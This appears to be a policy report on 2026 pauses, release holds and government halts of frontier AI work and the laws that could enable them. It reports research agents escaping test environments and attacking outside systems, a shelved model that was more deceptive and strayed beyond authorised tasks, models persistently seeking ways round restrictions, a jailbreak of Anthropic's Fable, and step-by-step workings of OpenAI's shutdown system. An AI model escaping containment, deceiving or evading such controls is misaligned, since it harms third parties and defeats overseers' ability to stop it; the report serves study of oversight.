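| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use by the most capable models | A confirmed fix and more adversarial testing |
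| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Release of one model | None, because a later model replaced it |
| Anthropic, next model | No incident | Pretraining | January at the earliest |
| Anthropic, waiting period | The end of training for a model that advances the frontier | Use of that model in capabilities research | 14 days |

### OpenAI's August pause

On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that AI agents it was testing had broken out of their test environment and were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was running the models with reduced safeguards to measure their full cyber abilities. The accident therefore happened during the kind of test that a capability threshold depends on.

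OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates this pause to late July. OpenAI announced it on 18 August, after it had ended.

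The evidence about Astra was the later of the two triggers for this pause. OpenAI concluded only on 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level. If Kahn's date is right, the pause had already begun by then, so the incident is the more likely cause. However, the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It is therefore hard to tell whether either event alone would have led to the pause, which a regulator would want to know before copying the trigger.

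The Astra finding also set off a narrower pause. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes the Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI will "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has "specified" adequate safeguards and security standards. The literal wording would let the company restart once it had written these down. OpenAI instead paused the Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter controls and let the rest continue. This was tougher than the literal wording because each job had to meet the controls, but looser because development of the model never stopped completely. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work into the new environments first.

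Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The executives who decide are also responsible for the company's products and revenue. They kept the largest planned run on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the models were aligned and the safeguards worked. That is a sensible condition for ending the pause, but outsiders could not tell when OpenAI had met it, because "more evidence" is not a measurable standard.

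Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, called the August announcement "the case for safety by press release", the technology site tbreak reported. She asked whether voluntary safeguards could work without government oversight.

### The September pause

On 20 September, 33 days after that announcement, another OpenAI model gained limited access to the internet during testing. The company acknowledged a gap in its network controls, and Kahn concludes that the improvements made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. The improvements failed to contain the model, but they probably helped OpenAI notice the problem. In July, the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped. In September, TechSpot reported, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown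 then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it manually.

OpenAI paused more of its work in September than in August, when it had continued with smaller training runs and evaluations. This time it also stopped evaluating its most capable models, which made sense because both escapes had happened during tests.

Accounts of the pause's exact scope differ. According to the company's statement, it covered running the models with tools, whereas Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for recursive self-improvement, wrote that "all inference" for the most capable models had stopped. Researchers could still have asked the models for ideas or had them write training material under the narrower version, but not under Carroll's.

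OpenAI disclosed the pause five days after it began and later gave 1 October as its end, which makes it 11 days long. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that on 23 October, about three weeks after the stated end, the company announced that reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models had resumed. Some of the work may have restarted later than the rest.

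### What OpenAI changed, and how fast it can now stop

The main change was to take frontier training off the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an offline environment with several layers of isolation. The company tested it by having its strongest models attack it, which exposed weaknesses, including ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate.

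This kind of testing needs to be repeated with every stronger model. OpenAI reported in July that the model built for long-running work often kept looking for a way around a restriction, where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. A restriction that stopped an older model may fail against one that makes many more attempts.

In November, OpenAI described a central system for stopping work, which addresses the failed shutdown directly. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system tracks every research job that runs a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. An article on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), gives the steps:

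1. The monitoring system, or a person, decides that a job must stop, and Control Room marks the job as terminated.
2. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. The software finds that it does not and refuses the request, so the model can't continue.

The delay of up to 35 seconds happens because the software stores permissions briefly instead of checking them for every request. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the system is working again. In November this protection covered all research on frontier models, and OpenAI was extending it to other research.

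The 35 seconds begin only when a person or program decides to stop the job. In September the alert took up to 15 minutes, and the rules OpenAI adopted in August give staff 30 minutes to show that an alert is false. A similar run could therefore continue for about 46 minutes if staff used all of that time, or about 16 minutes if the monitoring system stopped it without waiting for them. Either would be a large improvement on September, but most of the remaining delay comes from detecting the problem and deciding what to do.

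Control Room also works only on jobs that need output from a model, such as reinforcement learning and evaluations. Ordinary pretraining uses stored data, so a company would probably need a separate control to stop it.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

During the September pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to the 28 September Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

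This was a release hold triggered by the model's behavior, whereas the August restrictions on the earlier Astra model had concerned its capabilities. A company that tested only for dangerous capabilities could easily have released GPT-6.1 Astra, since none of the reported reasons suggests that it was too capable for OpenAI to handle.

The hold applied only to GPT-6.1 Astra, not to the rest of the GPT-6.1 family. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a 26 October safety report for the related GPT-6.1 Terra and includes GPT-6.1 Sol among the company's latest models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so customers waited only some weeks longer than planned for a new flagship. The hold on GPT-6.1 Astra appears to have been permanent.

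### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On 30 November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January to address safety and security concerns. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he said neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision.

Anthropic's delay is a pause in the narrow sense, because one stage of work on one model can't start until the company decides that it is ready, though the rest of its development continues. Amodei, however, doesn't present the delay as a pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it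 safely.

A delay before pretraining acts earlier than any of OpenAI's pauses did, when there is no new model to escape or misbehave. Its weakness is that Anthropic has publicly given only an earliest start date, not a condition for ending the delay, whereas OpenAI had a specific gap to close in September. The length of the delay is also unclear, because it depends on when pretraining would otherwise have begun. The delay is at least a month if Anthropic had planned to start in early December, but a January start would involve no delay if the plan had been late January.

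Anthropic will also try out a 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research meant to make future models more capable. As worded, the rule doesn't cover safety research or sales to customers, and Anthropic itself decides which models advance the frontier. Amodei describes the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. It is much shorter than the nine months that Lifland and colleagues suggested, and it will help only if Anthropic uses the time to look for problems.

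### What the pauses cost, and who could confirm them

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had involved "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. The two stoppages together lasted about 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October. This total overstates the loss because smaller runs continued during the August pause and staff could do other work, but it also leaves out the longer hold on the largest run and the time engineers spent rebuilding many jobs before restarting them. The extra monitoring, unlike the stoppages, continues to take up resources.

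The pauses affected customers much less. The August pause covered training, and tbreak noted that OpenAI's service for users in the United Arab Emirates kept running. Lotz reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. However, OpenAI was selling a new flagship model about six weeks after the second pause ended, so pauses of this length evidently did not stop it from competing.

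No outsider appears to have confirmed that any of the work stopped, though outsiders did find signs of the misbehaviour that led to the pauses. Kahn reported that Transluce, an independent research firm, had found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. Such evidence can show that a model has escaped, but a contained model can keep training for weeks without leaving a trace on the public internet. OpenAI moved its training offline, which made an escape less likely but also made the training harder for outsiders to observe.

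The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's word. Lying outright would have been risky for the company because many employees would have known. Interpreting the pause's scope loosely would have been much safer, especially when its own descriptions were inconsistent about whether all inference had stopped. OpenAI did not announce that outside assessors would work inside the company until November, after both pauses, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

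### Delays for other reasons

AI companies often miss release dates for reasons unrelated to safety. In May 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had put off releasing Behemoth, then its largest model, because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. That August, the Financial Times reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had delayed a model after technical problems training it on Huawei's chips. From outside, these delays looked much like a release hold or a training pause, because an expected model did not appear.

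The delays at Meta and DeepSeek are poor evidence of how much a company gives up when it pauses for safety. Meta gave up little by holding back a model that might have disappointed its customers, and DeepSeek could not have finished on time. A company that pauses for safety gives up work it could have continued. OpenAI's September pause is the clearest example, because the company was training and testing its most capable models until it chose to stop.

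The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is dangerous, but it is also a bad product, so OpenAI might have held it back for commercial reasons alone. Nothing in Anthropic's announcement of its delay suggests that the company was short of chips or data, but there was no incident against which outsiders could check its explanation. Companies now earn some credit for being cautious, so they have a reason to describe an ordinary delay as a safety measure. This would be harder to do if developers published their triggers in advance and recorded when they crossed them.

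### What a voluntary pause can't show about a mandated one

The technical lessons should apply reasonably well to pauses ordered by a regulator. A regulator could require every frontier developer to have a central way of stopping jobs, and could test it before an emergency. OpenAI's job-by-job review in August would be harder to reproduce because it depended on engineers who knew what each job did and had good reason to help. If a company opposed the order, the difference between "all inference" and "inference with tools" would probably become a legal dispute.

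A government-ordered pause might set a company back more or less than a voluntary one. A company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, whereas an order covering all of them would leave their relative positions much as they were. But OpenAI chose which work to exempt and which to restart first, and a government might not allow that. It might also stop a large run when doing so is far more expensive than at the time the company would have picked.

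OpenAI's two stoppages were short, and in both its engineers had a specific security problem to work on. These cases reveal little about a year-long pause, during which researchers might move to other countries and investors might withdraw. They also can't show how a developer behaves when it thinks a pause is unnecessary, because such a developer doesn't pause. Companies chose to begin and announce all the known pauses, and there is no public record of the times they considered stopping and decided to carry on.

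## What happened when governments ordered a halt?

In an order on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use either of its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. The department lifted the order 18 days later, on 30 June. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

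### What set off the order

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic released both on 9 June. A person close to the company said that the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release, according to a Reuters article in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

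Within three days, officials learned of a report by researchers at Amazon who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. The jailbreak got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic later repeated the exercise with other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

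If those results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere, and the order responded to a false alarm. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. But the government had the same report and could have run the same comparison, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. The better argument for the order is that only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's abilities, so even a harmless bypass might have been a sign that a harmful one would follow.

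Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that no developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks. It distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one kind of behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range, and said that testers had not found a universal jailbreak for Fable. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. This is a fair criticism of the trigger, because a regulator acting on jailbreaks needs some measure of how severe each one is.

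Anthropic has since proposed such a measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The measure would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first criterion.

### Did the government give a reason?

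Bloomberg and Reuters both saw the letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, but described it differently. Bloomberg's article, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters reported that he acted because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

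The two accounts are compatible. Lutnick cited a rule that applies when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and so asserted that the risk existed. He did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The company therefore knew which law to obey but had to work out for itself what to fix.

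In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, he would neither confirm nor deny it, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he said the department had evaluated the risks itself and pointed to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see how CAISI's evaluation supported a shutdown, unless officials were worried about something other than the safeguards.

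### How a limit on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown

The order reached so many people because export law also applies to foreigners inside the United States. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Anthropic could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses, because both a user in Delhi and an Indian engineer working in Texas needed a licence.

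Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and very little time to build one. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), another law firm's analysis, puts the time allowed for compliance at roughly 90 minutes. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Checking was even harder for business customers, many of whom had built the models into their own software. Anthropic might have known which company held an account but not the nationality of each employee whose work passed through it.

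Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Those users still had access to the company's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8. The order was meant to keep Mythos, a potential hacking tool, from hostile governments, but it also took the model away from partners who were using it to find and repair security flaws and had no close substitute. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to secure AI of its own.

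In its effect on development, the order resembled a release hold more than a training pause. Anthropic could still train any model, and the order affected development mainly through the company's foreign employees, who could no longer use the two models without a licence. That must have been inconvenient, because Anthropic uses its models in its own research, but American staff could carry on.

### Was the order legal?

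The department acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a single company that it now needs a licence. New export rules normally require public notice and a comment period, but these letters do not. Just Security notes that the department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. Kessler told the House committee that the letters don't need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. One department could therefore impose a halt in an evening. That speed is a considerable advantage in a real emergency, but it also meant the department could decide what counted as an emergency without anyone else's agreement.

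Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- **Emerging technology:** a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
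- **Military intelligence:** the export regulations let the department require a licence when an item might be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries.

The second ground fits the order poorly because the rule names particular countries, including China and Russia, while the order applied to foreign nationals from every country. Mayer Brown calls that breadth unprecedented.

Both grounds depend on whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if the technology or source code stayed where it was. A bill in Congress would give it authority over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators think it lacks that authority now. Harvard Law Review adds that a user of Fable receives only answers, not the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).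 Under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly work out the source code from it.

The government's best counterargument is based on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train its own. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. If they can reproduce a model's abilities from its answers, giving them access to the model looks more like transferring technology. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor writing in Lawfare, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He has also suggested that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone build a controlled item, although the letter restricted the models rather than their answers.

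The order looks strongest where it covered employees who handled the weights and weakest where it covered ordinary users, who were nearly everyone affected. Within a week, Rep. Liccardo's office questioned the new use of the department's powers in its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). On 23 June a customer sued to cancel the order, arguing that it exceeded the department's authority. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) identifies the customer as Legion, a litigation technology startup with employees in Canada. The department withdrew the order a week after the suit, which removed most of what Legion wanted the court to undo.

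### How the order ended

Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice" and set no exit condition, so Anthropic had to negotiate one. Its technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June, a second letter let Anthropic restore Mythos to a list of approved organisations, about 100 according to Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026). It also exempted those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but only for Mythos. Fable, the version with the stronger safeguards, stayed off the market for several more days. Restoring Mythos first makes sense if officials were more worried about unknown members of the public than about a more dangerous model in the hands of users they had chosen.

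The final letter, on 30 June, withdrew the controls altogether, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

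Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to catch the Amazon technique. It blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. The company has publicly promised to give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to provide staff to help test both. It has also promised computing power for government research.

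The classifier dealt with the flaw that prompted the order, but most of the other terms concerned Anthropic's future relations with the government. A regulator that imposes an open-ended halt can ask for almost anything to end it, and a company losing customers every day has little reason to refuse. Some of these terms are probably good policy. Early government testing might well have caught the jailbreak before release. But if the government wants these terms from Anthropic, it should presumably want them from every frontier developer, and a private letter is a poor way to do that. Anthropic has said it supports a government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

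### A voluntary review with an export-control threat behind it

The government was already preparing a milder procedure. On 2 June, ten days before the order, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government would help choose those partners.

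According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft would have allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. The 30-day limit is weaker than it sounds because it ends when trusted partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long the public must then wait. The order also doesn't specify what happens if the government's tests go badly.

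OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first model to go through something like this process, before the framework existed. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to restrict the launch. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before release. A source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

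On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer. In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders. It also said that the model did not reach its own Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Under the company's rules, the model could therefore be released with suitable safeguards.

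CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. It had previewed the model to officials for about a month before that launch, so the process took roughly six weeks in total.

When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI its approval, a White House official objected. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models and that the executive order rules out mandatory licensing.

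This is nearly right as a description of what that order does. Under its text, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing or approval scheme. But another section preserves every department's existing legal powers, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic. In July, Kessler told Congress that if developers did not follow the voluntary route, they now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI received its request while Anthropic's models were still offline, so although it could legally refuse, it had just seen what might happen if it did.

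Officials also had to choose who counted as trusted, and neither the executive order nor the letters published a standard. The Express Tribune, carrying a Reuters report, said the choices had been criticized as unfair and opaque. Early access to a more capable model is commercially valuable, especially in cybersecurity, where an approved company could find flaws that its competitors could not. A release hold that exempts selected customers can therefore distort competition, even if it lasts only two weeks.

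### The unpublished framework

*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News) reported that the administration had met its 1 August deadline and that an official said the framework was final. The White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On 10 September, CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished.

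Part of the White House's AI vetting plan became public after a meeting with large technology companies on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan would exempt cheaper models whose weights anyone can download. The exemption spares small developers a review they could hardly afford, but it leaves out the models for which review before release matters most. Anthropic could switch Fable off in an evening, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. A halt after release would therefore be useless if a cheap open model ever reached the abilities that worried officials in June.

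In September, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups called for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that secrecy favours the large companies, which had read the rules, over open-source developers, most of whom had not. The government has a reasonable case for keeping the tests classified, because a detailed test of hacking ability might help an attacker, and a developer could train a model to do well on it. Those reasons don't justify hiding the rest of the framework. A company can't plan for a review without knowing which models it covers, how long it lasts and what counts as passing.

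### Earlier halts under data-protection law

Privacy regulators had stopped AI services and training well before 2026. Their powers were meant to protect personal information rather than prevent catastrophes, but they had clear legal authority to stop a company from using people's data while they investigated.

Italy's data-protection authority acted first. On 30 March 2023, it used the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a fault in ChatGPT had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. The authority also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models, had not informed the people whose data it collected, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day.

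On 11 April, the authority published a list of what OpenAI had to do by the end of the month. The company had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to the use of their data in training, and add an age check. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after the block began. The halt stayed inside Italy because a company can estimate a user's location from an internet address, whereas the American order required Anthropic to know each user's nationality. OpenAI also received a public list of conditions within two weeks of the block, while Anthropic never received one.

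In the next two cases, the halt applied to training. Meta planned to start training its AI models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts in late June 2024. Privacy campaigners complained to regulators in eleven countries, and the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta in the EU, asked the company to wait. Meta agreed on 14 June. It did not start training on the posts until 27 May 2025, after European regulators had issued an opinion on how privacy law applies to AI models and Meta had given users more notice and an easier way to object. The pause lasted 347 days, much longer than either American case, although the regulator had only requested it.

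On 2 July 2024, Brazil's data-protection authority issued a formal order suspending the part of Meta's new privacy policy that allowed training AI on Brazilians' posts, and threatened a daily fine of 50,000 reais if Meta disobeyed. Meta switched off some of its generative AI features in Brazil while it negotiated. The authority lifted the suspension on 30 August after accepting a plan under which Meta would notify users, make it easier for them to object, and exclude the data of people under 18.

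Meta could keep training its models on other data throughout both pauses. The regulators had stopped it from using one kind of data and had no view on how capable the models should be, so these were training pauses only in a very narrow sense.

### Stopping access and stopping development

On 28 September 2026, during OpenAI's second pause of the year, Florida's attorney general asked a court to bar the company from developing new models without independent safeguards. The order would have restricted development itself, whereas every other halt described here concerned who could use a model or what data went into it. It would also have replaced OpenAI's own review with an outside one, which neither of the company's pauses had included. The hard part would be defining "independent safeguards" precisely enough for a judge to decide whether OpenAI had them.

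The request evidently did not stop OpenAI's work. The company resumed frontier training in October and released a new flagship model in November.

| Case | Trigger | Legal basis | What stopped | Days | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Data leak and privacy concerns | GDPR order | Access in Italy | 28 | Published list of changes |
| Meta in the EU, 2024–25 | Planned use of public posts | Regulator's request under the GDPR | Training on Europeans' posts | 347 | Regulators' opinion, more notice and easier objection |
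| Meta in Brazil, 2024 | New privacy policy | Order under Brazil's data-protection law | Training on Brazilians' posts | 59 | Approved compliance plan |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Reported jailbreak | Export-control letter | Access worldwide | 18 | New safeguard and negotiated commitments |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Cyber abilities | None, a White House request | General release | 13 | More government testing |
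| OpenAI in Florida, 2026 | Development without independent safeguards | Request to a court | Nothing evident | – | Independent safeguards, if ordered |

None of these actions is known to have stopped a company from training its next frontier model. The American government acted on more advanced models than the other governments did, but only on finished ones. OpenAI and Anthropic could still use GPT-5.6 and Mythos to build their successors, except that Anthropic's foreign staff could not do so during the first two weeks. The privacy regulators did regulate training, but their condition concerned consent and notice, and Meta could meet it without making its models less capable.

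The choice of legal tool explains much of this. Officials in June 2026 used existing powers that were meant for other purposes. Export law covers what leaves a country or reaches a foreigner, so it gives officials little power over an American company whose American employees train a model in an American data centre. Privacy law could in principle stop a whole training run if the company had no right to the data, but a developer can avoid that by changing the data.

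## Which laws and bills would let someone stop a project?

A law written for AI could regulate training directly, which export controls and privacy rules mostly could not, but few such laws exist. The European Union's AI Act lets a regulator take a general-purpose model off the market, though it may not let the regulator halt one still in training. The American states with AI laws require companies to disclose their safety plans but give no official the power to stop a project. Stronger powers to halt a project appear only in bills and proposals.

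### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP falls into this category. Developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

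Articles 91 to 93 let the Commission act in stages:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. If the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so. The developer must give access, which can include the source code.
3. It can tell the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

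The Act calls this last step a "request", but a developer that ignores one can be fined under Article 101 up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. Oddly, the harsher measure has the vaguer test. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, but it can restrict or recall a model whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". Article 93, which grants these powers, doesn't limit how long a restriction can last. A developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts, but they apply in the meantime unless a judge suspends them.

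These powers concern a model's place on the European market, so a developer willing to give up its European customers could keep training. Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a model reaches the market or goes into service. In October, The Next Web reported that some lawyers think this exemption covers the internal tests in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped and attacked outside systems. If they are right, the Commission cannot act against a dangerous model until its developer puts it on the market or into service.

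There is a decent argument against that reading. Article 55 requires developers to address systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, and the word "development" would add little if everything before release were exempt. But the duty applies to providers, meaning companies that put a model on the market, so it might cover a model's development only if the model is eventually released. The Act might then never apply to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved.

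The Commission may soon have to take a position. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The duties already applied when Hugging Face was attacked, but the enforcement powers began about two weeks later. OpenAI's second escape, in September, happened after those powers began.

### State laws that require disclosure

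California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new model when they release it, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The law does not let state officials delay a release or stop a training run.

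The law makes a company's own promises partly enforceable. A large developer violates the law if it doesn't follow its published framework, so one that had promised to stop training at some threshold would risk a penalty for continuing. However, a million-dollar penalty is very small for such a company, and it can change the promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

An earlier and much stronger California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers, before training a model, to have a way to shut it down completely. It would also have let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

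The final version of New York's RAISE Act contains no power to halt a project. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, and the final text removes that ban and closely follows SB 53. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect in January 2027.

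Illinois followed with a similar law, SB 315. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the three laws as an emerging consensus that Congress should build on. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), none of them guarantees that a company's safety framework is adequate. This matters for pauses because an official who can't reject a bad safety plan can't stop a project because of it.

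### The FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out a power to halt projects in much more detail. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put the bill forward in July. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could therefore halt a training run, which no government is known to have done in 2026.

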